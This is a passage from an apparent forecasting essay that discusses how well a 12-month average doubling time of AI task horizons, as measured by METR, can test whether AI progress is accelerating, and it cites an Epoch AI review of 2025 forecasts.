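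A 12-month average measures the rate of growth, so forecasting it correctly does little to support any particular growth curve. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found something similar in the previous year's survey, which had 421 participants and asked about other benchmarks. People who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later, because a year was too short for this difference to show up in their scores.

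Repeatedly measuring the average doubling time over the previous 12 months would test whether doubling is getting faster or slower. If the first doubling took 4.5 months from March 2025 and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the average should be about 4.2 months in February 2026 and 3.1 at the end of 2026, a fall of a quarter. The reported average has fallen only from 3.7 to 3.6 months. This is only mild evidence against the 10% rule, because measurement error could shift a one-year average by about 20%, and METR's higher scores for late-2025 systems on version 1.1 make growth since then look slower. By the end of 2027, the rule implies an average of 1.8 months, half the current figure.
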